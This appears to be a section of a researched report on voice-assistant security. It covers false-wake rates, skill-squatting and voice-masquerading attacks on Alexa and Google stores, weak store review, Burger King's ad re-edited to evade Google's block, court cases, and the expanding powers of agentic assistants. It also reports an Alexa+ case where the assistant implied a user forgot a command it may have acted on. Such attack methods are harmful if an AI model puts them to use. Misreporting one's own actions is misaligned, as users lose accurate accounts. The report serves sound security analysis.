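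The researchers tested the language model with and without the stored descriptions on 3,667 logged interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had labelled as unintentional. At the middle of three thresholds, the model caught 41 per cent of false wakes with the descriptions and 25 per cent without them. On requests with noise or other problems in the recording, the descriptions reduced its false alarm rate (the share of genuine requests it blocked) from 10.9 to 6.5 per cent. At the lowest threshold, the model blocked fewer genuine requests with the descriptions than without them, but it also caught fewer false wakes, 43 per cent instead of 55.

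The paper's most prominent result is a 54 per cent reduction in errors on 180 interactions that the system had not learned from. The researchers had chosen only interactions that the plain model got wrong, so tossing a coin would have reduced errors by about half. The other results were measured partly on interactions that the system had already learned from. Saraswat and colleagues call the work preliminary. Even at the middle threshold, 59 per cent of the false wakes still got through.

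### From the laboratory to the living room

Playing television is a good way to compare speakers, since each one is exposed to the same words at the same volume, but it doesn't reliably show how often a particular household's speaker will wake. The speakers in the first study had new accounts and had never adapted to a family's voices. They were also exposed to hundreds of actors talking at an average of 131 words a minute, a rate few households keep up for long. Dubois and colleagues repeated part of their test outside the cabinet and saw no significant difference, so the cabinet is probably a minor problem.

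Schönherr and colleagues' material allows a rough check, because one of their samples consisted of dinner parties recorded in real homes.

| Wake word | False wakes in 120 hours of television series | False wakes in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 94 | 1 |
| "Amazon" | 38 | 10 |
| "Alexa" | 31 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 31 | 3 |
| "Echo" | 18 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 3 | 7 |
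| "Hey Siri" | 2 | 1 |

Cortana woke about 19 times less often per hour at the dinner parties than during the television series, while Google's speaker woke about 12 times more often. The counts are small, and the dinner guests spoke fewer words than actors do. But if the type of speech can change the rates this much in opposite directions, no single factor can convert a television rate into a household rate.

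Both studies also left out activations by the real wake word, which an owner would find just as unwelcome when the word comes from the television. During four days' worth of news programmes, the speaker set to "Amazon" woke 12 times by mistake and another 62 times because someone said the word, usually referring to the company and sometimes to the rainforest. Amazon the company counts such activations as false wakes, and including them would make that speaker's rate about six times as high.

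Neither group counted how many false wakes ended in an action, such as a call or a purchase. Manufacturers are better placed to do this. Amazon, for example, lets customers review their stored voice recordings, including those from false wakes, so it could count these actions in real homes, at least for customers who save their recordings.

All the hourly rates here come from speakers tested in 2019 and 2020, and detectors may well have improved since then. None of these studies measured Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home or a wearable assistant, and the 2026 Samsung study gives no hourly rate. A count of false wakes would also leave out any remarks that Alexa+ mistakes for requests in Follow Up Mode.

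## Audits of voice app stores and confusable names

In skill squatting, unlike in a false wake, the owner does make a request, but the assistant opens the wrong skill. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups studied how easily this could happen by testing how well assistants recognised skill names, collecting the names in the app stores and submitting their own skills for review.

### Why a spoken name is a weak address

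Someone who types a web address can check the letters, and only one party can hold that address at a time. Spoken names have neither safeguard. The speech recogniser must transcribe the name correctly, and the assistant must then match the text to one of thousands of skills. Any developer can register a name that sounds like an existing one, and Alexa even allows the same spelling.

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) describes two skills in Amazon's store whose names sound identical. Phish Geek offered facts about the American rock band Phish, and Fish Geek offered facts about fish. A customer who wanted facts about the band complained in a review of Phish Geek that it said things like "Some fish have fangs!" The mix-up was probably an accident. Even a perfect speech recogniser could not have told from the sound alone which skill the customer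 wanted.

Until April 2017, Alexa customers had to enable a skill before using it, much as they install an app on a phone. Amazon then dropped that requirement, so a spoken name can now open a skill the customer has never heard of. The skill runs on its developer's server, and while it is open, Amazon passes it the text of what the customer says. The customer may not realise whose software is answering. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the light on an Echo shows the device's state but not which skill is active.

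### Recognition errors that repeat

To exploit a recognition error, an attacker has to predict it. Kumar and colleagues tested whether Alexa's errors were regular enough to predict. They used recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers, ten from each of six regions. They submitted each recording 50 times because Alexa sometimes transcribed the same file differently.

Alexa got 68.9 per cent of about 572,000 transcripts right. Many of its errors would be of little use to an attacker, since it misheard the typical word in 15 different ways. But it misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, and for each of these, a single wrong word made up more than half of the errors. In eight of the 24 cases, the two words sound alike, and in ten others they differ by a single speech sound.

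The researchers tested whether such errors would open the wrong skill. They identified Alexa's typical mistakes from half of the speakers, then built 27 pairs of skills, one with the intended name and one with the name Alexa tended to produce instead. They then requested the intended skills in the voices of the other 30 speakers.

The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, though that is a generous measure. The published rates average 59 per cent across all 27 pairs. Eighteen of the wrong skills opened more than half the time, and three opened every time. Transcript errors did not always predict which skill would open. Alexa had got one word wrong in every transcript, nearly always in the same way, yet the skill with the wrong name never opened, and the researchers could not explain why.

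The errors also depended on the speaker. Alexa recognised 71.9 per cent of the words spoken by women and 66.6 per cent of those spoken by men. The researchers chose 23 more pairs because Alexa's errors on them came mostly from speakers of one region or one sex. In 18 of these, the wrong skill opened significantly more often for that group than for speakers overall.

The wrong skill opens in this way only if the recogniser gets the name wrong, someone has registered a skill under that incorrect name, and the assistant chooses it. Kumar and colleagues registered such skills themselves, in a developer test environment that customers could not reach. Their rates therefore apply only where a skill with the incorrect name exists, and they had to assume that Alexa chooses between public skills in the same way.

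### Real users and wrong skills

*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019; a different team from the one behind DolphinAttack) also surveyed 156 owners of Amazon Echo and Google Home speakers, recruited online. Of these, 28 per cent said they had opened a skill they did not intend to. The question covered all their past use of the speakers, so the figure is not a rate per request. Nor does it show whether the recogniser, the name or the owner was at fault.

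The survey also showed that people rarely say a skill's name on its own. When the researchers asked for example requests, half of the Echo owners and 41 per cent of the Google Home owners included "please" at least once. Both assistants chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request, so a skill with "please" in its name could open instead of the one the customer wanted, even if the recogniser got every word right.

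The researchers tried four common additions with ten target skills in each store. The skill with the longer name opened in 37 of the 40 combinations on Alexa and 10 of the 40 on Google's assistant, although they found Google's protection easy to bypass. *SkillFence* (2022) calls all these methods "voice-based confusion attacks", along with another that relies on common variations in how people speak.

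Google's assistant was also better at recognising skill names. The researchers picked 100 skills at random from each store and had people ask for them from a foot away in a quiet meeting room. On average, Alexa misrecognised 45 of the names a participant spoke, and Google's assistant misrecognised 6. An error usually did no harm, because the assistant still opened the right skill unless another skill had the misrecognised name. When the researchers registered a small sample of skills under such names in test mode, more than half opened every time in place of the intended skill.

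Kumar and colleagues had decided on ethical grounds not to publish any test skills, but Zhang and colleagues published some after their university's ethics board approved. Four of their skills in Amazon's store played sleep sounds under names identical or similar to that of a popular skill. A fifth, with a distinctive name, served as a control. All were harmless and collected no private information.

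Over three weeks, the four confusable skills had 872 users, with anyone who opened two of them counted twice. (The paper's introduction gives 2,699 users in a month and does not explain the difference.) Users of the four skills closed them immediately five to twelve times as often as users of the control did. More than a fifth of the requests that the four skills could not handle were for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

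This is the best evidence that customers outside a laboratory have opened the wrong skill. The researchers could not determine how often this happened, because they could not count the requests that correctly reached the popular skill. "Sleep sounds" is also an ordinary description, so some users may have been happy with any skill that played such sounds.

### Skills that pretend to close

A skill that opens by mistake can do more harm if the customer thinks it has closed. When a customer said "stop", Alexa passed the word to the skill, which was supposed to close itself. A malicious skill could say goodbye and stay open, or pretend to hand over to another skill and then answer in its place. Zhang and colleagues call this voice masquerading. Any skill the customer has opened could do it, even one without a confusable name.

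Users had little warning of an attack. In the survey, 30 per cent had experienced trouble closing a skill. To judge whether a skill had closed, 78 per cent relied mainly on a goodbye or silence rather than the device's light. Among Alexa users, 91 per cent had closed skills with "stop" and only 14 per cent with "exit", which Alexa carried out itself and a skill could not ignore. Google's assistant played distinctive sounds when a skill opened or closed, but participants did not notice when the researchers imitated them.

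In the researchers' tests, a skill could stay open after a false goodbye for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google's assistant, and it would receive the text of anything the assistant picked up in that time. Customers made 9,582 requests to the skills the researchers published, including 485 attempts to close the skill and 52 attempts to open another. A malicious skill could have exploited these attempts, which made up about one request in 18, but the researchers' skills did not.

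### How common confusable names were

Kumar and colleagues collected 23,368 different skill names from Amazon's store in December 2017. They used the speech sounds that Alexa tended to confuse to identify 381 pairs of skills it was likely to mix up, and estimated that 72.5 per cent of skills could in theory have a confusable rival. Both figures are predictions, and when the researchers tested the same method on 12,869 ordinary words, Alexa made the predicted error on only 3,606 of them.

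Zhang and colleagues searched the names of 19,670 third-party Alexa skills for names that sounded alike or differed only by common extra words. They found a match for 4,718 skills, or 24 per cent. Many of these had exactly the same name as another skill, including 66 called "cat facts". A smaller group of 2,630 skills, or 13 per cent, had a match that was spelled differently.

On Google's assistant, which did not allow identical names, the same method flagged only 4 of 1,001 skills. Much of the difference from Amazon could be due to the size of the store rather than Google's rules. Google's store was about 20 times smaller, and a skill is less likely to have a similar-sounding rival when there are fewer others. If the risk rises in proportion to the size of the store, Amazon's 13 per cent would correspond to about 0.7 per cent in a store as small as Google's, not far above the actual 0.4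 per cent.

Amazon's store still had skills with duplicate names in 2021. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collected 90,194 skills from seven national stores. According to Threatpost (2021), 9,948 skills in the US store shared a spoken name with at least one other.

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, used three accounts to test ten groups of identically named Alexa skills. If the customer had already enabled one of the skills, Alexa opened it. Otherwise, it opened the one with the most reviews. A newcomer would therefore rarely displace a popular skill with the same name, at least while the reviews were genuine. This ranking does not help if the speech recogniser mishears the popular skill's name as a rival's, because the popular skill then no longer matches the request.

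### What store reviewers let through

Amazon and Google reviewed skills before publishing them and could have rejected confusable names. But when Zhang and colleagues submitted six such names, five to Amazon and one to Google, all of them passed.

Cheng and colleagues tested the review process more thoroughly between April 2019 and July 2020. They submitted skills that each broke one of 55 content and privacy rules, for example by advertising to children or collecting personal information without a proper privacy policy.

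| Store and category | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the researchers' 234 rule-breaking skills at the first attempt and the other 41 after the researchers revised and resubmitted them. Reviewers usually tried fewer than three spoken responses per skill. They sometimes rejected a skill and later approved it with the same violation. The researchers once submitted 20 skills in ten minutes from a single account, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all the same day.

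These skills broke rules on content and privacy, not on names, so their acceptance rates do not measure how many squatted names would get through. The rates do show that approval was poor evidence that a skill was honest. Yet in the researchers' survey of 203 users, 71 per cent of Alexa users and 90 per cent of Google Assistant users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content.

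Lentzsch and colleagues found weaknesses that a more careful review would not have fixed. Amazon did not verify developers' names, so anyone could publish under the name of a trusted company. NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa* (2021) reports that the researchers also published a skill and, after Amazon approved it, changed it to ask users for more information. They could do this because the skill's code was on their own server, where Amazon could not inspect it.

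### How Amazon and Google responded

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to both companies in February 2018, and both acknowledged that the problems were new and serious. Three months later, according to the researchers, Amazon still had no defence against squatting and only a limited one against skills that pretend to close.

After the 2020 audit, Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added checks to its review. Google promised continual improvements, removed a children's skill that asked for the user's name, and paid the researchers a reward. In 2021 Amazon told Threatpost that it also monitored published skills and blocked or quickly deactivated any offending ones it identified. None of these audits retested the stores after the changes, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

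### Whether anyone was squatting on purpose

Kumar and colleagues examined their 381 pairs by hand and found eight that deserved a closer look, but they found no clear evidence that any developer had intended the confusion. Zhang and colleagues found a more suspicious case, a skill whose name made sense only as the end of a request for a popular rival. They still said they had "little idea" whether real attackers were using either of their methods.

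*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* by Lentzsch and colleagues gives the firmest answer because it covers by far the most skills. It found "no substantial abuse of skill squatting in the real world". *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) describes test skills that changed their behaviour after approval and went undetected for a long time. The researchers searched the store for other skills that exploited the same weaknesses and found none.

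An outside audit could easily miss a careful attacker. Auditors can read a skill's name and description and talk to it, but they cannot inspect the program on the developer's server, and a skill that behaves well during the audit may behave differently the next day. Still, an attacker who wanted many victims would need a name close to that of a popular skill, and auditors can check names more completely than anything else in the store. Deliberate squatting was therefore probably rare up to 2021, despite many opportunities. None of these studies identified a customer who had lost money or data to squatting.

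### When nobody says a name

Google closed its store of third-party voice apps, then called Conversational Actions, in 2023, so the figures for it are historical. Amazon kept its skills, and according to its *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), customers on the original Alexa can still use all of them, which presumably includes those with confusable names.

Amazon has introduced add-ons for Alexa+ that give the assistant's language model tools to call. By default, customers still ask for an add-on by name, according to Amazon's *Design Guide*. Amazon's *Functional Requirements*, last updated in July 2026, now require that name to be easy to pronounce and unambiguous. Kumar and colleagues recommended in 2018 that Amazon check whether each new name sounds like one already registered, but the requirements do not mention such a check.

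Customers can also describe what they want and let Alexa+ choose the service. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* advertises Natural Discovery, which suggests services based on the customer's situation and apparent intention, with the slogan "No name recognition required". *Alexa's New Skill Resumption and Name-Free Interaction Simulate Human Memory* (2020) reports that Alexa could already choose some skills this way.

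If nobody says a name, the recogniser cannot confuse it with another, though it can still get other details wrong, such as a city or a date. The larger change is that the language model matches the request to descriptions that developers write. A developer who wants more customers has a reason to write a description that fits as many requests as possible. An exaggerated description is thus the closest equivalent of a squatted name, and it could attract requests from customers with any accent. Amazon's requirements forbid developers to exaggerate what a tool can do and call for descriptions clear enough that each tool matches a different kind of request.

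Mistakes also become harder to define. A customer who asks for Phish Geek and gets Fish Geek has clearly got the wrong skill, but one who asks for a hotel in Miami has not named a company, so there may be no single right answer. The selection is clearly wrong if the service cannot do what the customer asked. It is harder to judge if the service can do the job but charges more than a rival or belongs to a company the customer would have avoided.

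The store audits did not test this kind of selection, so their rates do not apply to it. Language models sometimes choose the wrong tool even when nobody is trying to mislead them, as in the benchmark of 100 recordings described in the first section, but that benchmark did not include companies competing to be chosen. To measure the risk, researchers would need to offer a model several services that do the same thing, some with exaggerated descriptions, and count how often it picks one that the customer would reject.

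Amazon has kept tighter control over add-ons than it did over skills. When it published *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* in July 2026, the developer tools were still in preview and Amazon was working with selected partners. A stranger could not open an account and publish dozens of add-ons the way Cheng and colleagues had published skills. Developers must also submit updates for review, according to Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons*.

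Amazon's *Choose the Proper Alexa+ Integration Approach* explains that Alexa+ can use tools on a partner's own server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. An old weakness may therefore remain, because a review of the add-on's description would not necessarily reveal a later change in how that server behaves.

The most direct way to avoid choosing the wrong add-on is to ask the customer. The *Design Guide* says Alexa will ask when several add-ons could fulfil a request, whereas the *Functional Requirements* allow the assistant either to ask or to select an appropriate provider itself. They also require the customer's explicit confirmation before any payment, but the customer would notice a wrong choice at that point only if they could tell which company was about to charge them. On devices with screens, the add-on must clearly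 display the partner's name and branding. For speakers without a screen, the requirement is to read back "all key details", and Amazon does not specify that these include the company's name.

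## Incidents recorded outside the laboratory

Press reports and court records describe assistants that recorded conversations, sent messages or changed settings without being asked. Where the trigger is known, it was ordinary speech from a broadcast or from people in the room, and none of the well-known cases involved a hidden command.

### Broadcasts, accidental and deliberate

In January 2017 the San Diego television station CW6 reported that a six-year-old in Texas had used her parents' Amazon Echo to order a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies. A presenter commenting on the story said "Alexa", and viewers complained that their own speakers had responded. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) reports that the speakers tried to order dollhouses and that Amazon enabled voice purchasing by default. Fortune (2017), citing the station, reported that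 some speakers had placed orders, although only "a handful" of people had complained.

The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none. Amazon told the site that a customer had to ask for a product and then confirm the purchase with a spoken "yes". In Snopes's tests on two devices, Alexa never ordered anything without stating a price and asking for confirmation. The broadcast probably woke some speakers, but there is no good evidence that it caused a purchase. The girl's order did arrive, but it is partly unexplained, because Alexa seems to have replied that it could not find an answer, judging by the log her mother showed in an interview.

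Other broadcasts had already caused similar accidents. The BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* describes a 2014 advertisement for Microsoft's Xbox that turned on many viewers' consoles. In 2016, a story on the American radio network NPR about the Echo reset a listener's thermostat, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*. This is a better example of an unwanted action than the dollhouse incident, because the temperature actually changed.

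In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with a television advertisement. An actor addressed Google's assistant and asked about the Whopper, and the speakers replied with information from the burger's Wikipedia page. They stopped responding to the advertisement later that day, apparently because Google had blocked it. That night, Burger King aired altered versions during two talk shows. A spokeswoman said these had "100% triggered" the speakers, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

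That is the advertiser's own claim, and it is unclear how many speakers responded. Still, Burger King behaved like an adaptive attacker, changing its recording within hours to get past a defence. It wanted attention, so it had no reason to hide the sound, and it boasted of a 300 per cent rise in "social conversation" on Twitter. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, called the stunt outrageous but not illegal.

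An episode of the cartoon *South Park* had a similar effect on Alexa in the same year. Viewers' Echos added items to shopping carts and set alarms for 7 a.m., according to *Voice assistants hear things we don't*, an article by the security company Kaspersky. The article does not say how many homes this affected.

### The Portland recording

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that an Echo had recorded her and her husband at home and sent the audio to one of his employees, 176 miles away. The employee phoned to warn them that someone was hacking their devices, and convinced them by mentioning their conversation about hardwood floors. Amazon confirmed that the Echo had sent the recording by mistake, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC13, *Amazon* (2018).

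According to Amazon, a word that sounded like "Alexa" woke the speaker, which then treated the next part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message and matched background talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether the name was right and interpreted more background talk as "right".

The woman said the device had not audibly warned her before sending anything. Amazon said the device had spoken twice. Both accounts could be true if the volume was low or if the couple, who had Amazon devices in every room, were too far away to hear, but neither side has confirmed this. Amazon's explanation also relies on logs that no one else has publicly examined. The company called the event "extremely rare" and said it was considering ways to make it even less likely.

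A North Carolina man had reported a similar case the year before, according to WHYY: his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. In the Portland case, the assistant asked for confirmation, as it would before a purchase, but accepted an answer from people who were talking to each other. Requiring a spoken "yes" therefore offers little protection if the speech that caused the mistake can also supply the answer.

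### The lamp nobody asked for

The evidence is weaker for an Alexa+ case from early 2026. TechRadar's *'Maybe you're developing a case of selective hearing'* describes a Reddit post by a user who said Alexa+ had switched on a smart lamp without being asked. When the user complained, the assistant's replies implied that the user had forgotten asking. The user then asked for a recording of the command, and Alexa+ replied that its activity log showed no recent voice commands. Other Reddit users described similar experiences.

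TechRadar reports no explanation from Amazon. If the log was complete, no voice command turned on the light, and a schedule, another app or a fault in the lamp is a more likely cause. But the only account of the log came from the assistant, and a language model can give a confident answer without checking the records. Alexa+ may therefore have had a false wake or misclassified a remark as a follow-up request. Amazon's engineers could investigate by comparing the stored audio, the tool calls and the lamp's own history. Without those records, the action is unexplained and the report is not evidence of an attack.

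### What the lawsuits established

Apple, Google and Amazon have faced class actions in the US over recordings made after false wakes. Apple and Google settled before trial, so no court decided whether the main accusations against them were true.

Plaintiffs suing Apple alleged that Siri had recorded people who had not said the wake phrase and that Apple had shared some conversations with advertisers, Fortune (2025) reported. Apple denied all the allegations, according to Consumer Reports. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement, which it found fair, but did not find that Apple had done what the plaintiffs alleged. The settlement covers people whose private communications Apple obtained or shared through "an unintended Siri activation", but that phrase only defines who is covered.

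The size of the payment is not much evidence either. According to KQED's *Apple to Pay $95 Million to Settle Lawsuit Accusing Siri of Eavesdropping*, the plaintiffs' lawyers said Apple might have owed $1.5 billion if it had lost, while Apple maintained it would have won. KQED points out that large companies often settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

On 13 October 2026, a court gave final approval to a $68 million settlement between Google and users of its voice assistant. *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that users complained of receiving advertisements after the assistant mistook their words for a wake phrase. They also alleged that Google had sent recordings to outside contractors without permission. Google denied wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports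 that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Anyone who had bought an eligible device could also claim, so this figure does not show how many people Google recorded by mistake. In 2022 the judge refused to let users recorded because of false wakes sue as a class, but the settlement includes a group for them, whose members should receive about $2 to $10 each.

The Amazon case has produced the most useful evidence. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's introduction, an average of one to three per device per month. False wakes made up about 1 per cent of recordings. According to the order, a device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second, and wrongly wakes about once in a million checks.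 That is about 2.4 false wakes a month, which is consistent with the other estimate.

These rates are far lower than those with continuous television. At the rate Schönherr and colleagues recorded for "Alexa", a speaker exposed to four hours of television a day would wake falsely about 38 times a month. Detectors may have improved since that test, and Amazon's average presumably includes many devices in quiet rooms. Amazon may also have missed false wakes that nobody reported and its software did not recognise. The figures are not trial findings, and the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. Still, the figures are the best public estimate of how often these speakers wake falsely in real homes.

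If only one false wake in 100 million ended with a message to the wrong person, hundreds of millions of false wakes would still produce a few cases like the one in Portland. The lawsuit is about recordings, however, so it does not show how often false wakes led to messages, purchases or other actions.

The judge dismissed the claim that Amazon had deceived its customers about false wakes, because the company had disclosed that they happened. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to reinstate their consumer-protection claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that the court refused to let people who lived with an Alexa device registered by someone else sue as a class, because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised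 recordings Amazon had made of each person. Three of these people may continue with individual wiretapping claims over false wakes, but the court has not yet decided whether Amazon intentionally intercepted their conversations.

### No confirmed criminal use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an inaudible command, adversarial audio or skill squatting against the public. Kingsley (2026) reports in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, that the Light Commands researchers said they had seen no sign of malicious use. Kingsley doubts that claim but offers no counterexample.

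Kingsley finds that the documented real-world use of hidden sound is advertising. In 2016 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 developers whose apps appeared to contain code from the company SilverPush. The code could use a phone's microphone to detect inaudible signals from a nearby television and log what was on. SilverPush said American programmes did not contain the signals at the time. A year later researchers found similar signals in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities. This shows that businesses will use inaudible sound in public when it is profitable, but these signals identify a place or a programme to an app designed to detect them and cannot make an assistant carry out a command.

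The evidence on skill squatting is more ambiguous, because a suspicious name can have an innocent explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) says squatting might already be happening, and cites two skills, one about scuba diving and one about soccer, that both opened under the name "space geek". But the developers could have copied a template and forgotten to change the name. *SkillVet* (2021) suggests that free templates may also be why so many skills are called "Cat Facts".

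Incident databases can make attacks appear more common than they are. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on AudioHijack titled *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*. The entry's AI-generated explanation classifies the research as an "AI Incident" that caused direct harm, but the researchers ran the attacks only in their own tests. The AI Incident Database files a 2017 Fox News story, *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses*, under the more neutral title "Amazon Alexa Responding to Environmental Inputs", though the Fox headline still presents the orders as fact. Anyone counting attacks therefore has to read the individual entries.

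### Why there may be no known attacks

Practical difficulty is a good explanation for why inaudible commands are absent from the recorded incidents. They generally need a nearby transmitter with a clear path to the device, or access to the table under it. Adversarial audio often fails in an unfamiliar room. Skill squatting was much easier, as test skills published in Amazon's store proved, so difficulty cannot explain why researchers found no clear abuse of the stores.

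Criminals also had easier ways to make money. A phishing email can reach millions of people, including those without a voice assistant, and a stolen password can give direct access to an account. Someone who only wants to make speakers respond can use ordinary speech, as Burger King did.

Attackers had little to gain from the older assistants. A thief who triggered an Alexa purchase would still have needed a spoken confirmation, and the goods would normally have gone to the owner, who could return physical products for free. Apple said it had designed its HomePod speaker to prevent commands from doing things like unlocking doors, according to Business Insider India's *Attackers can use audio frequencies beyond human hearing to exploit smart speakers*. Low rewards and easier alternatives probably explain the lack of known attacks better than technical difficulty does, because they also apply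 to skill squatting.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. The Portland couple learned about their recording only because the recipient called them. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, most participants mistook the researchers' "malicious" skills for Alexa's own features. A successful inaudible command could look like an ordinary request in the assistant's log, and an owner who noticed the result might blame a fault. But widespread theft would leave bank records and prompt complaints, even if investigators took time to find the cause. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large-scale theft than against occasional spying.

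A more capable assistant would mainly increase the attacker's reward, because one successful command could reach the owner's messages, money and home. An attack could also be harder to notice if the assistant completed several steps without speaking, although a log of its tool calls would help investigators afterwards. Phishing would remain easy, but it would lose some of its advantage over voice attacks if a voice command could reach the same accounts. Ultrasonic signals would have the same range, but adversarial audio would be much easier to deliver to an assistant that automatically opens recordings from messages or websites.

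## What assistants may now do, and how that changes the harm

How much an attacker can reach with a single accepted command depends on the product. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home run mainly on speakers and displays in the home, and Siri runs on Apple's phones, watches and speakers. ChatGPT Voice lets people talk to OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations. Users can speak or type to them.

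### What each assistant can reach

Alexa+ has the widest range of actions inside the home. According to Amazon's launch announcement (2025, updated July 2026), it can order groceries and restaurant meals, book tables and appointments, and control home devices. Amazon also describes Alexa+ arranging a repair without supervision by finding a tradesperson on the web, logging in, booking the visit and reporting back. In July 2026 Amazon introduced a checkout that lets partner services charge the payment method saved in a customer's account. It also named Yale Home, best known for door locks, among the first brands to use a new toolkit for home devices, but did not mention unlocking doors.

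Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes an assistant that handles home controls, music, calendars, notes and reminders. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can also ask what their cameras have recorded. Siri has sent messages, placed calls and controlled home accessories for years.

ChatGPT Voice can use any apps the user has connected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, and in the company's Work product it can create documents and operate a browser. Fortune (2026) reported that it also works with OpenAI's programming agent on desktop computers. As the default assistant on an Android phone, ChatGPT currently offers only conversation and text replies, but Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found evidence that OpenAI is working on adding calls, text messages and a view of the screen.

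Dots and Muse have the broadest access to accounts. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and takes voice calls, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot can also fill in saved passwords with permission and, in the US, pay at a checkout once the owner approves the purchase. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its owner, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Two weeks after Muse's launch, Meta announced live voice conversation, shopping and control of a Mac, according to *Metaの個人AIエージェント「Muse」、AIグラスにも対応へ* (2026) on the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE.

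In the table, a dash stands for "not confirmed", not for "no".

| Assistant | How it accepts speech | Messages | Purchases | Bookings | Locks | Files | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | One wake word, then follow-ups without it | Texts | Groceries, meals, Amazon goods | Tables, appointments, repairs | A lock maker is a partner | Documents, emails and photos the customer shares | Amazon account, linked services |
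| Gemini for Home | One wake word, then follow-ups without it if someone has switched that on | Linked services | – | – | – | Notes, lists, camera history | Calendar, photos, tasks |
| Siri | Wake word | Texts and calls | – | – | Apple said the HomePod would not unlock doors | – | – |
| ChatGPT Voice | No wake word once the user opens a session | Depends on connected apps | – | – | – | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Connected apps |
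| Dots | Voice call, presumably without a wake word | Connected inbox | Yes, in the US | – | – | Own cloud computer | Over 4,000 apps, saved logins |
| Muse | Live conversation, presumably without a wake word | Email | Yes | Travel | – | Can operate a Mac | Everyday apps, own browser |

An update can give an old speaker or display a more powerful assistant, and Google does not let a household switch back afterwards. In *Gemini for Home voice assistant*, Google promises compatibility with all its speakers and displays released since 2016, including the first Home Mini, whose false wakes Dubois and colleagues counted.

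### A simple model of harm

The expected harm from unwanted commands in a year is the product of four terms:

H = N × a × f × L

N is the number of exposures (sounds the assistant might treat as a request), a is the chance that it accepts one, f is the chance that an unwanted action follows, and L is the average loss from such an action.

Suppose a household plays television for three hours a day near a speaker that wakes falsely 0.95 times an hour, the highest rate in the television tests. The speaker would wake falsely about 1,040 times a year, a figure that already combines N and a. Suppose also that one false wake in 10,000 leads to an unwanted action. The second column repeats the calculation with the rate from the Amazon lawsuit, one to three false wakes per device per month, and one device per home.

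| Illustration only | Highest television rate | Rate from the Amazon lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| False wakes per home per year | 1,040 | 12 to 36 |
| Unwanted actions per home per year | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Unwanted actions per year in 10 million homes | About 1 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The second column is probably more realistic, because the 0.95 came from one speaker during one series. But the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the results in both columns are proportional to it. Manufacturers could replace it with a measurement, but they have not published one.

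Giving an assistant more authority hardly affects a, because the microphone picks up the same sound whatever the software can do afterwards. It raises f because each new function increases the number of overheard sentences that amount to a valid request. An assistant that only plays music and sets timers can do nothing with most of them. It also raises L, because functions that involve money or private messages make a mistake more harmful. If f triples and L rises tenfold, the expected harm rises thirtyfold even if the number of false wakes stays the same.

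An average loss can be misleading when a few actions cost far more than the rest. It is more accurate to calculate the loss from each kind of action separately and add the results: H = N × a × Σ(fᵢ × Lᵢ). An action that costs $10,000 and follows one false wake in a million adds one cent of expected loss per false wake, the same as an action that costs $1 and follows one in a hundred. A count of unwanted actions would consist almost entirely of the cheaper kind and give little idea of the total harm.

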